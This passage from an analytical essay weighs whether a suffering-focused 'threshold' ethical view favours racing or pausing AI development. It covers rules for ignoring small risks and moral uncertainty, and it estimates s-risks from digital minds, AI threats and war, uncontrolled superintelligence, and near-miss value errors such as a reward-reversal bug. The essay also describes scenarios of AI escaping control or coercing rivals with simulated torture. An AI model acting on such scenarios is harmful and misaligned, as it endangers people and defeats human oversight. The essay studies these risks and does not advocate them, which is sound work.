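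2. Add a one-in-a-million chance that the hour of pain will be just above the threshold instead. In return, double the amount of happiness for certain. This seems to be an improvement.
3. Raise the chance to two in a million and double the happiness again. This also seems to be an improvement.
4. Continue for a million steps. The pain is now certain to be above the threshold, and the happiness has grown by a factor of 2^1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits.
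5. By transitivity, this last world is better than the first, and so better than an empty world. Happiness can therefore offset suffering above the threshold.

To make each step harder to refuse, the critic suggested that the extra happiness could come from longer lives for people who would have died young. Alternatively, each step could relieve huge numbers of people of severe suffering below the threshold.

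The standard rule rejects step 2 and every later step because each raises expected extreme suffering by one-millionth of an hour. This answer is more principled than the one defenders have to the plain argument, where they must say that two nearly identical pains somewhere in the sequence differ enormously in importance. But it means refusing to double everyone's happiness because of a one-in-a-million chance that one person's pain will be slightly worse.

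Bergman could reply, as with the plain argument, that pain feels radically different once it crosses the threshold. But the sequence still works if we replace the milder pain with a pinprick and the worse one with torture, because probability can rise in small steps even if suffering can't.

With such a large gap, though, refusing the first step seems less odd. Many people might turn down a one-in-a-million chance of 70 years of torture, whatever the reward. The argument is hardest to resist when the two pains feel almost the same, but Bergman questions whether a threshold can separate two such pains.

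Step 2 also relies on continuity, the axiom that the standard rule violates. Someone who has already rejected continuity on reflection learns nothing new from the argument, except perhaps how serious the drawbacks of rejecting it are.

The standard rule has even worse implications when the alternative to a small risk is milder suffering. If a trillion cases of near-agony are less bad than one extreme hour, the rule favours inflicting near-agony on a trillion people to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of that hour. A cut-off avoids this result. In the sequence, someone with a 1% cut-off could accept the first 10,000 steps and reject the next one. But that next one-in-a-million increase in risk, though hardly different from the 10,000 before it, would then outweigh any amount of happiness.

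### Lee-Stronach's way of ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach thinks a lexical view can use a cut-off without contradicting itself. The main example is an official who is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and who believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a pedestrian's death. Pedestrians might be careless, which would have the following consequences:

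| | Chance of carelessness | Harm to public safety if careless | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | 2 | 0.9 |

The standard rule favours keeping the limit, because 0.9 is less than 1. Lee-Stronach suggests that the official should disregard any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative, for instance at odds below 1 to 99. The official then ignores the 0.1% chance, so the expected harm from raising the limit falls to zero and the official should raise it.

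The cut-off depends on the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. The official should use the one that would have the best expected results for public safety if followed as a general rule. A government that investigated every conspiracy theory would probably protect people less well than one that ignored most of them.

This is a good defence of ignoring some risks when time is short, but a weaker defence of the verdict about the speed limit, because the official has already worked out that raising the limit causes more expected harm. Ignoring the 0.1% chance makes sense only if people who follow such rules do better over many decisions than people who trust their calculations. The choice between racing and pausing is important and there is time to study unlikely outcomes, so the same reasoning supports a very low cut-off or none at all.

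Lee-Stronach's reply to the problem of two acts is that people must decide how to describe the possibilities before applying the cut-off. With two independent risks of 0.9%, there are four possibilities:

- neither act causes extreme suffering (98.2%);
- only the first does (0.89%);
- only the second does (0.89%);
- both do (0.008%).

Each of the last three, taken separately, has odds below 1 to 99 relative to the first, so the cut-off removes them all. Combined into "at least one act causes extreme suffering", they have a probability of 1.8%, which is high enough to keep. Either description gives consistent advice, and Lee-Stronach thinks the moral theory should determine which to use. A theory concerned with fairness might separate the risks to different groups, while one concerned with a nuclear disaster might use only the overall chance.

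On a threshold view that counts everyone's suffering equally, it doesn't matter which act causes the suffering, so we should combine the risks from different acts before applying a probability cut-off. But the same reasoning applies to a hundred acts, or to everything a government will ever do, and once we combine enough risks, the cut-off excludes almost nothing.

### What a cut-off hides

Someone who ignores small risks can also end up ignoring a large one by dividing it into smaller possibilities. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who ignore risks below 0.3% and want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101, and each has a 0.2% chance of being hit.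 Boris may not fire because his risk is above the cut-off, but Doris may because the risk to each building is below it.

Smith gives a similar example with a pile of 10 million pills, ten of which are poisoned, and a cut-off of one in five million. Giving a friend a random pill carries a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning them, which is above the cut-off. But the chance of picking any particular pill is only one in 10 million. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is below the cut-off, including the safe ones, so no outcomes are left to calculate with.

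Lee-Stronach compares each possibility with the most likely one, so at least one always remains. But redescribing the possibilities can change the verdict. Barrington points out that splitting a safe outcome into two equally likely versions halves the probability of the most likely one. A danger that was too unlikely to count may then count, even though nothing about it has changed.

Barrington next objects that people who ignore a risk also ignore its size. Suppose a doctor ignores risks below one in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient, and adding a chemical that turns it pink raises the chance to one in a million. Since the doctor ignores both risks, the two vaccines seem equally good.

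Ignoring a risk also means ignoring how bad the outcome would be. Barrington imagines a car rigged to set off all the world's nuclear weapons if it hits anyone. A driver who considers the chance of hitting someone on the way to work small enough to disregard will treat the rigged car and an ordinary one as equally acceptable. This is the most damaging objection to a threshold view. If a 0.1% risk is small enough to ignore, it makes no difference whether the outcome is one hour of extreme suffering or agony for trillions of minds.

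In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith suggests using the ignored risks to break ties. The doctor would then choose the ordinary vaccine and the driver the ordinary car. But if the rigged car were the only one available and getting to work had some benefit, there would be no tie to break, so the driver could still take it.

Barrington's own proposal is to rule out acts that are too risky, instead of ignoring unlikely possibilities, and then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. For a threshold view, this resembles a limit on expected extreme suffering. Such a limit doesn't depend on how we describe the possibilities, because splitting an outcome into parts leaves the expected amount unchanged. But two acts that each just satisfy the limit can jointly exceed it, unless it applies to all of someone's acts together.

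### Risk as abnormality

Smith tries to keep the idea of a negligible risk by measuring risk in terms of abnormality. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would call for special explanation, given the evidence. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip, we would expect to find a reason, such as tampered brakes. Smith thinks people are permitted to ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes but should weigh the rest by their probabilities.

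Suppose someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine building and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second is only about 0.02%, so a rule that ignores probabilities below a cut-off might ignore every second, and so the whole risk. But infection in the first second would need no more explanation than infection at some point during the hour. On Smith's account, neither is abnormal, so the visitor can't ignore either.

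The difference is in how the two measures treat combined possibilities. If X and Y can't both happen, their probabilities add up:

Pr(X or Y) = Pr(X) + Pr(Y).

Abnormality follows another rule, whether or not they can both happen:

ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y).

If a normal outcome is split into finer possibilities, at least one of them is still normal, so listing the poisoned pills separately can't remove the danger they pose.

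The rule for abnormality also resolves Huemer's problem of two acts, at least when each disaster would be abnormal enough to ignore. The possibility that at least one occurs is then at least as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so the acts are permissible both separately and together. But the same reasoning applies to any number of acts. With a hundred independent 0.9% risks of this kind, people could ignore the possibility that anything will go wrong, even though the probability that something will is about 60%. Someone who cares about preventing extreme suffering has good reason not to accept that.

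The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that Smith's approach could allow people to ignore extremely severe dangers. Smith replies that it could, and that ignoring them is sometimes right. One route to a grocery shop might take a driver slightly closer to diplomatic buildings, slightly raising the chance of a crash that kills a crucial negotiator and leads to nuclear war. Smith thinks the driver may ignore that risk and choose the shop by distance and prices.

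The grocery example is persuasive because a nuclear war caused by a shopping trip would need a lot of special explanation. Mass suffering from AI might need little, if the evidence showed a well-understood way for a policy to lead to it. People would then have to count that risk even at a low probability. Without such a route, they could ignore it however much suffering it would involve.

Smith allows people to choose the best option either by the ordinary calculation or by one that leaves out abnormal outcomes. If the first calculation favoured pausing and the second favoured racing, both would be permissible.

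None of these repairs gives a threshold view a satisfactory principle for ignoring small risks. The more defensible position combines Bergman's view that every chance counts in principle with practical shortcuts for when investigating a risk would take more effort than it's worth. This position is still very demanding, but it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the possibilities or groups their acts.

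### When the threshold view itself is uncertain

People can be unsure whether a threshold view is true, as well as unsure what will happen. Suppose someone has 99% credence (degree of belief) in classical utilitarianism and 1% in a threshold view. A common proposal is to treat this like any other uncertainty and weight the value each theory gives an option by the person's credence in that theory.

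Even at 1% credence, the threshold view almost entirely determines the result. In the invented example, racing leads to 40 expected units of extreme suffering and pausing to 30, but racing brings 9,000 more units of ordinary welfare. Classical utilitarianism favours racing if it gives a unit of extreme suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness. The threshold view counts extreme suffering in a separate first number. A 1% credence in that view reduces this number to 0.4 for racing and 0.3 for pausing, but pausing is still preferred because its number is lower. The other 99% of credence affects only the second number, which would matter only if the first were tied.

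Reducing the credence in the threshold view to one in a billion doesn't change which option ranks higher, because both options' first numbers shrink in the same proportion. Bergman mentions moral uncertainty as a reason to apply the view moderately, but under this method someone who almost entirely rejects the view still has to act as though it were certainly true.

Other lexical views can determine the choice in the same way. Some people might give 1% credence to the view that supreme bliss outweighs any amount of suffering. They would then need to know how much supreme bliss it takes to match a given amount of extreme suffering, and neither theory specifies this.

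The method also assumes that values from different theories can be measured on a common scale. In a podcast interview, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that someone split evenly between classical utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism should give suffering twice as much weight as usual. This follows if both theories value suffering equally and only one values happiness. Bergman objects that someone who starts from negative utilitarianism could just as well double the weight of happiness, and would still find that no amount of it outweighs severe suffering. Without a neutral scale, there's no obvious reason to prefer MacAskill's calculation.

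The simplest way to keep a theory with a small credence from deciding everything is to act on whichever theory one finds most plausible. Someone with 1% credence in a threshold view would then ignore it. But this rule also ignores theories that one takes seriously. A person with 51% credence in classical utilitarianism and 49% in a threshold view would accept a huge increase in torture for a slight gain in total welfare.

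This method depends on how we count theories, much as a cut-off depends on how we count outcomes. If someone has 60% credence in classical utilitarianism and 40% in a threshold view, the method selects classical utilitarianism. But if they split the 60% evenly between two versions that define happiness differently, each gets 30%, and the method selects the threshold view.

Nick Bostrom has proposed letting moral theories bargain in an imaginary parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. With 1% of the seats, supporters of a threshold view couldn't dictate every decision, but they could trade votes. They might support the majority on almost everything in return for a little money for research into preventing the worst suffering. Bergman also favours some form of bargaining.

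This is an attractive way to divide a budget, but it helps less with a single choice between two policies, where a small minority may have nothing to trade. The outcome also depends on which decisions the delegates can bargain over and what happens if they fail to agree. If supporters of a threshold view hold more than half the seats, they could outvote everyone else unless the rules protect minorities.

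We could instead put the theories on equal scales by scoring each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0, then weighting the scores by credence. We can also add a third policy to the example, slower development, with 31 expected units of extreme suffering and nearly all the benefits of racing.

| | Racing | Slower development | Pausing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from classical utilitarianism (99%) | 1 | 0.995 | 0 |
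| Score from the threshold view (1%) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weighted score | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.010 |

Slower development ranks first. The 1% credence in the threshold view is enough to change the result of a close decision, but not enough to make a pause the top choice when classical utilitarianism ranks it far below the alternatives.

The drawback is that the scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a reckless policy that has 1,030 expected units of extreme suffering and that classical utilitarianism ranks level with pausing. On the threshold view, the scores for racing and slower development rise to 0.99 and 0.999, because both now look good next to the reckless policy. The weighted scores become about 1.000 for racing and 0.995 for slower development, so adding an option that nobody would choose changes the decision to racing.

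With equal scales, a decision also can't count as more important under one theory than under its rivals. People who hold a threshold view believe that much more is at stake in preventing torture than in increasing happiness, and the scores don't reflect that. But if this claim counted in full, the view would again determine the decision even at a small credence, so any method that prevents this has to limit the claim's weight somehow.

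For a single choice such as racing or pausing, equal scales seem more useful than the other two methods because they let a small credence influence the result without determining it. But people may also be unsure which method to use. If someone has 90% credence in equal scales and 10% in weighing theories by expected value, and combines the two methods by expected value, the threshold view again determines the result. To prevent that, they have to choose a method without weighing the alternatives by expected value.

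## How racing and pausing could each lead to extreme suffering

The amounts of extreme suffering in the examples so far were invented. Replacing them with real estimates requires listing the ways advanced AI could lead to agony and judging how racing or pausing would change each one. There is little evidence to draw on because most of these outcomes have never happened, and nearly all the published numbers are subjective guesses.

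Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by cause. Suffering is incidental if it is a side effect of something people want, as in factory farming. It is agential if someone inflicts it on purpose, and natural if no powerful agent is involved, as with disease and predation in the wild. Baumann calls the examples informed guesses and warns that they may cover only a small fraction of the risk, with the rest coming from dangers nobody has thought of yet. Those unknown dangers could strengthen the case for either racing or pausing.

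Writers on s-risks usually lump together suffering of every intensity, so their estimates don't say how much of it would cross a threshold.

### Suffering that already exists

A pause would begin in a world that already has a great deal of agony. Some people are dying of painful diseases or being tortured, and many more animals are in misery. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Anthony DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. Wild animals are even more numerous. A threshold based on intensity might count only the animals that go through something like a botched slaughter, while one based on lifetime welfare might count most of those in factory farms.

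Advanced AI might end much of this. The guide argues that future people will probably have both the desire and the technology to remove familiar causes of suffering such as congenital disease, and that cultivated meat may make farmed animals unnecessary. It gives less reason for hope about wild animals, since future people may prefer to leave nature alone or to spend their effort elsewhere. The main precedent, the Industrial Revolution, is also discouraging because it made people much richer but made factory farming possible. Sotala and Gloor (2017) also discuss both the suffering that a superintelligence could prevent and the suffering it could cause.

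If advanced AI ended all present suffering as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption for racing, a one-year pause would add one year of suffering at today's level. That is terrible, but an s-risk in Baumann's sense would be several orders of magnitude worse. A future that was 1,000 times as bad as today and lasted a million years would contain as much suffering as a billion years at today's level. The pause would therefore offset the suffering it added if it lowered the chance of that future by just one in a billion. If it raised the chance by one in a billion, it would do about twice as much expected harm as the delay alone.

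Under the standard rule, present suffering therefore rarely decides the comparison unless a pause's effects on the larger risks almost exactly cancel out. But someone who disregards very unlikely futures could consider present suffering the best argument for racing, because it is certain.

### AI systems that can suffer

A company that has trained one AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow. If the system can suffer, and something about its training or work is agonising, the number of victims could grow as fast as the supply of chips. Baumann notes that animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that negative reward signals might make machines learn more efficiently too. Nobody knows whether such a signal would feel like anything to a machine.

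*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) contains the most detailed forecasts, drawn from a survey of 67 experts in early 2025. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and covered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent thought such minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle. The median probability that someone would create one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Assuming the first one arrived by 2040 and came from machine learning, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its arrival.

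These are opinions about something nobody knows how to detect. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

Twenty percent of survey respondents expected the total welfare of digital minds to be negative ten years after the first one is created, while the average answer was slightly positive. Some thought that developers would design happy minds, or that happy minds would be more productive. Others expected developers to ignore welfare and users to treat digital minds as tools. Applying a threshold view requires an estimate of how many of these minds would be in agony, which can't be worked out from their total welfare.

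Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that digital minds could soon outnumber humans because copying is quick. Such minds might also live through many lifetimes in a few hours, so if what matters is how long suffering feels, a training run that went wrong over a weekend could contain more agony than a human could experience in a lifetime. Most experts in the survey expected only a small share of digital welfare to occur before a system's release, but some thought that intense suffering during training might outweigh everything else.

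In *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, Metzinger proposes banning all AI research until people can be sure that conscious machines won't have hellish lives. Caviola and Saad asked about a narrower measure, a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds, and only 8 of the 65 respondents thought it would be bad. But Caviola and Saad told them to ignore enforceability, and some respondents doubted that a ban on digital minds was possible without slowing down AI in general.

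Several respondents worried about what would happen when a moratorium ended. If available computing power doubled every year during a five-year pause, companies could run 32 times as many digital minds at its end as at its start. They might then create a huge population at once, without having learned anything from a small one. A pause that also limited chip production would mostly avoid this.

An agreed pause would probably reduce suffering of this kind while it lasted. Its long-term effect would depend on whether people used the time to learn which systems can suffer and to pass laws protecting them. Racing means creating such minds sooner, when people know less about them. A pause by one country might change little, since the survey's median respondent expected the United States to produce 40% of digital minds and China 30%.

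### Threats and war

A state with advanced AI could threaten to torture a billion simulated people unless a rival gives up some territory. The rival might care about the simulated people but refuse, because giving in would invite more threats. The first state might then carry out the threat so that others would believe its next one. The result would be an enormous amount of agony that neither side wanted for its own sake.

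AI systems acting on their own could do the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide notes that they would have reason to avoid this outcome, since it would leave everyone involved worse off. But rational people also have reasons to avoid wars and still fight them, sometimes because each side has secrets or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove either problem. Threats of this kind also work best against someone who cares a great deal about suffering, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to hold a threshold view.

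There is better evidence about ordinary war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would make war more likely in several ways. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win. One side might also be overconfident because the other had secretly sabotaged its computers. And if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a country falling behind might attack before its rival's lead became decisive. They also say AI could promote peace, for example by monitoring arms agreements or helping countries make binding commitments.

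This is a good argument that racing raises the risk of war between states, and wars have always included agony. It is less informative about threats against digital minds, which could involve far more suffering and may depend on how people design AI systems to bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends research on this design problem, and a pause would help if the research could continue while people stopped developing more capable systems.

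A pause could also make conflict worse later. It would give more countries and companies time to catch up, so several of them might have AI of about equal strength when it ended. A party that won a race outright would have no rivals left on Earth to threaten. Tomasik, in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, gives a 72% probability that a single power of some kind will eventually control the Earth. Racing probably increases the near-term danger of war, but its long-run effect on conflict between AI systems is unknown.

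### Cruel and indifferent people

A single power could cause terrible suffering without fighting any wars if the wrong people ran it. Psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to occur together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide infers that people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. Such rulers have existed before, but they died or their own followers removed them. Tomasik points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a ruler who relies on machines can reprogram them to want to obey, which makes an internal rebellion unlikely.

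A ruler who isn't a sadist could still cause extreme suffering. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and some religious believers think that this suffering should never end. In one example from *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), people with such beliefs build an AI that does exactly what they want. In another, the builders give every living person a planet or a galaxy to run, with no rules about what happens there. If only one in 10,000 of eight billion people used theirs to torture others, people would be tortured in 800,000 of these places.

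Indifference may be the larger danger because it is much more common than cruelty. Most people who buy factory-farmed meat don't want animals to suffer, and slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour. A society that thought of digital minds as software could treat them with the same indifference. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can be helped or harmed. At the time, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might produce such minds. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values could make this kind of neglect permanent.

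Progress in controlling AI doesn't help solve this problem and may make it worse, since a tyrant also needs AI that follows orders. Better laws and wider moral concern would help, and an agreed pause would give people time to develop both. But time alone doesn't widen moral concern. People have known about conditions in factory farms for decades, and the number of animals in them has continued to rise.

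The effect of a pause by one country depends on who takes the lead instead. Someone who thinks the United States would treat prisoners, dissidents and digital minds better than China would has a reason to oppose an American pause. That reason is much weaker for someone who thinks neither government would consider digital minds at all. Nobody knows whether such a pause would increase or reduce extreme suffering, and nobody can settle the question by measurement.

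### AI that nobody controls

Gloor expects that if people lost control of a superintelligent AI whose goals had nothing to do with them, it would spread into space to get resources and build workers, factories and enormous computers. It might simulate the evolution of life on other planets to learn what kinds of rivals it could meet. Its workers or simulated creatures might be able to suffer, and it would have no reason to spare them if doing so hindered its goals at all.

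The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the AI's machines could suffer. Gloor argues that because evolution has produced many sentient minds, some of the easiest ways to build a capable mind may also make it able to suffer, but calls this only weak evidence. Tomasik gives reasons to doubt that most of the AI's activity would involve suffering. Once a factory is running smoothly, it may need only simple machines that repeat fixed steps and a few intelligent supervisors to handle surprises.

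Gloor also argues that an AI with modest goals could be worse than one with limitless goals. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to run few simulations, because each one uses up material that could become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no better use for a galaxy's resources than studying every possible threat to that paperclip. The same is true of an AI whose only goal is to keep its reward signal at the maximum. Gloor thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, might be especially likely to produce that kind of AI. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models, but mostly after training them on human writing, which may give the models quite different goals.

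The effect of racing is clearer for loss of control than for any other route. Rendall and colleagues argue that competitors who fear losing will cut back on safety work, which makes loss of control more likely. An agreed pause would give that work time to catch up. But these effects concern only the chance of losing control, and how much extreme suffering would follow is about as uncertain as anything on the list.

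### Values that are almost right

An AI that cares about humans but has some detail wrong could create vast numbers of them in terrible conditions, whereas one that cares only about paperclips has no particular reason to create anything like a human. Tomasik imagines an AI whose designers want it to simulate many happy lives. To save computing power, the AI simulates people too inaccurately, and they go mad. Because its goal is to create as many of these lives as possible, it fills galaxies with them.

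Gloor calls such cases near misses and says they may involve more suffering than an AI with unrelated goals would cause. A small near miss occurred in 2019, when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid answers that people rated badly. A bug reversed the goal, and the model learned to produce as many of those answers as it could. The error did so much damage because training had taught the model precisely what people disliked. Similarly, an AI that understood suffering in detail but had a reversed goal would be far more dangerous than one that had never learned to care about suffering either way.

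Tomasik concludes that the risk may be highest when people are only partly able to give an AI the right values. The example below uses invented numbers to show what this could mean for a pause.

| Designers' ability to shape an AI's values | Unrelated values | Near miss | Intended values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Excellent | 3% | 1% | 96% |

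A short pause that took designers from poor to moderate would make a near miss ten times as likely, while a longer one that took them to excellent would bring the risk back down to 1%. If designers were already moderate, even a short pause might help. Companies already train their models on human judgements of good and bad answers, so designers may well be past the poor stage, but nobody knows how far they are from excellent.

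Gloor suggests working on the worst errors first. For example, designers could give an AI a simple, harmless backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain checks. On a threshold view, a pause devoted to this kind of research would be more useful than one devoted to safety research in general. We can't say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of a near miss without knowing how long it would last or what researchers would do with it.

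### Suffering beyond Earth

Most of the largest estimates of future suffering assume that people or their AI systems settle space. They might take wildlife to other planets because they value nature, and the animals would face the same hunger, disease and predation there as on Earth. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the incentives to do this may be fairly weak, but people who love untouched nature might consider it worth the suffering. Digital minds would be easier to spread, since they need only computers and energy.

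Tomasik gives a 72% probability that human-inspired settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented. In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini gives 10%, but took the question to be whether suffering in space would exceed happiness. Stafforini gives a 99% probability that settlement would bring more suffering than existed before it. This second question is much closer to the one that matters on a threshold view, and Stafforini is more confident than Tomasik that suffering would increase, despite giving only 1% credence to a negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering. Both estimates are personal guesses, and they cover mild suffering as well as extreme.

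Settlers could also relieve suffering if they found animals living on other planets. Baumann considers this less important than the suffering that settlers might cause, since there is so far no sign of life elsewhere.

Racing would bring space settlement forward, and a pause would delay it. Settlement could last billions of years, so a ten-year delay hardly matters in itself. Whether people agree on rules before anyone leaves matters more, because settlements many light years apart would find it very hard to agree afterwards. A pause would help if people used it to make such rules. They could also make them without a pause, though they might run out of time if AI development moved very quickly.

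### Human-controlled and uncontrolled futures

The usual reason for supporting a pause is to keep humans in control of AI. On a threshold view, this is a good reason only if human control reduces extreme suffering, which is surprisingly hard to establish.

Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, argues that it isn't clear whether human control would be better or worse in this respect, and cites Tomasik's estimate of 52% for the claim that "Human-controlled AGI in expectation would result in less suffering than uncontrolled". AGI here means AI with general abilities like those of a human. Tomasik describes most of the numbers on his page as "quick intuitive guesses". He has thought about the question for years and is still close to undecided, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2 points above 50% as evidence for human control.

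Stafforini puts the probability at 5%, because uncontrolled AI would probably involve no suffering, while human-controlled AI would involve some. This low estimate is hard to avoid if uncontrolled AI would probably involve no suffering. But that depends on the AI's workers and simulations being unable to suffer, which Gloor and Tomasik doubt.

In the longer essay, from 2014, Tomasik tried to break the question into parts. The scores below are in arbitrary units, negative for suffering, and Tomasik calls them made up.

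| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers and other parts of the AI that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | not scored | −3.2 |
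| Finding ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The best argument for human control is that people have some empathy. They might design workers that don't suffer and run fewer painful experiments, as many scientists now try to do with animals. They could also notice a disaster and stop it, or discover new ways to prevent suffering. An AI with unrelated goals might make the same discoveries but would have no reason to use them.

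The best argument against it is that people would probably want far more conscious beings than an AI that made paperclips would, as companions, as characters in games or because they think more life is better. Even if nearly all of these beings were happy, a small fraction of a huge number could be in agony. Humans are also more likely than most possible AIs to want someone to suffer. Vinding adds that humans have a poor moral record, and that competition could push the future towards cruelty whoever controls it.

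Human-inspired AI comes out slightly worse in Tomasik's totals, though the 52% figure points slightly the other way. Raising the score for unforeseen discoveries from 50 to 70 would reverse the order of the totals. They also leave out near misses, which Tomasik discusses separately. If we took the totals literally, and a pause made loss of control 20 percentage points less likely, expected suffering would rise by about 3.6 units, less than 2% of either total. Someone with this outlook would think the main benefit people claim for a pause hardly matters on a threshold view, or even counts slightly against pausing.

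People who controlled a superintelligent AI would have as much power as the AI itself, so its power alone doesn't make it more dangerous than they would be. The danger from people depends on what they would do with that power. Vinding concludes that preventing horrific outcomes under human control is about as urgent as preventing them under AI control. That seems reasonable given how little we know, but one danger could still be much larger than the other.

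A probability near 50% also doesn't mean that the stakes are equal. Suppose there is a 52% chance that human control would lead to 10 fewer units of extreme suffering and a 48% chance that it would lead to 20 more. Human control is then more likely than not to be better, but it leads to 4.4 extra units on average. The standard rule uses that average, so someone applying a threshold view has to estimate how much worse each kind of future could be, as well as guess which is worse.

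Tomasik and Stafforini disagree about human control, but both give a 50% probability that faster technological innovation increases suffering in the far future.

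## Working out whether a threshold view favours racing or pausing

From the start, a pause would prolong any agony that advanced AI would have ended, and nobody knows whether it would reduce extreme suffering in the long run. People who hold a threshold view and follow the standard rule have to weigh that prolonged agony against the extreme suffering that a pause might prevent later.

### The break-even test

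Let L_R and L_P be the later extreme suffering to expect from racing and from pausing. Let c be the extreme suffering that the world already contains each year, T the length of the pause in years, and r the fraction of present extreme suffering that racing would have removed over that time. Pausing is better if

L_R − L_P > r · c · T.

In the invented example, L_R is 40 and L_P is 30. Suppose the world also contains 2 units of extreme suffering a year and the pause lasts ten years. Pausing then avoids 10 units later but adds 20r units during the pause, so it is better only if r is below one half. The table starts with r at 0.4 and changes one input at a time.

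| Change | Avoided later | Cost of delay | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 8 | pause |
| r is 0.6 | 10 | 12 | race |
| The pause lasts 15 years and prevents no more | 10 | 12 | race |
| The world contains 3 units a year | 10 | 12 | race |
| Rivals catch up, raising L_P to 34 | 6 | 8 | race |
| Racing brings a million more units of ordinary welfare | 10 | 8 | pause |

Under this test, wealth matters only if it changes how much agony there is, for instance because a richer country buys more morphine for dying patients.

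The value of r should be the share that AI would eventually remove, even if much of that relief would come after the pause had ended. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. This doesn't make r smaller, because a ten-year pause delays the whole process. A painkiller that racing would have delivered in year 12 arrives in year 22, so patients go without it for ten more years, just as they would if racing had delivered it immediately.

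A better reason for a low r is that some relief would come even during a pause. Under the long moratorium described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), narrow AI systems could still work on biological and medical problems. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose also keeps today's safe applications. A Semafor columnist argues that existing models could drive years of innovation if companies simply built more data centres. If advanced AI would eventually end 60% of present extreme suffering, and existing tools would end a quarter of that 60% during the pause, r is 0.45 and pausing is better by one unit.

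The results are this close because of the invented numbers. In reality, a slight change in the chance of an s-risk could matter far more than all the harm from delay.

### How long to pause

An r above one half may only mean that a ten-year pause is too long, and a shorter pause could still be better than racing. Suppose a pause prevents 3 units of later suffering in its first year, 2 in its second, 1.5 in its third, 1 in its fourth and 2.5 over the remaining six. If r is 0.6, each year of delay adds 1.2 units. The full ten years would add 12 units and prevent 10, but a three-year pause would add 3.6 and prevent 6.5.

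Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the same kind of comparison for deaths and extinction. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. Carlsmith thinks a few years of safety work could easily achieve that.

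As a pause gets longer, the risk of extreme suffering may not fall as steadily as the risk of losing control. If a short pause made near misses more likely and only a longer one made them less likely, a three-year pause could be worse than either racing or a ten-year pause.

### Shortcuts that change the verdict

Much of the public argument about pausing treats human control as safe. Vinding objects that this argument divides the future into doom and non-doom, though people who kept control could also cause terrible suffering. Suppose loss of control accounts for 15 of the 40 units under racing and 3 of the 30 under pausing, while people cause the rest. A pause then avoids 10 units, but someone who ignores the suffering that people cause will think it avoids 12. If r is 0.55, delay adds 11 units, so this mistake changes the verdict from racing to pausing.

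Other people count only the suffering that AI causes and leave out the right-hand side of the test. Any pause that slightly reduces later suffering then looks worthwhile, even if it lasts a century. But on a threshold view, the animals and patients already in agony count just as much as simulated people in the future.

Maximin errs in the opposite direction. The worst case is 3,000 units under pausing and 1,000 under racing, so maximin favours racing at every value of r. Critics who think a threshold view requires preparing only for the worst case could therefore conclude that the view favours racing even where it favours a pause.

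### Published positions and the best replies to them

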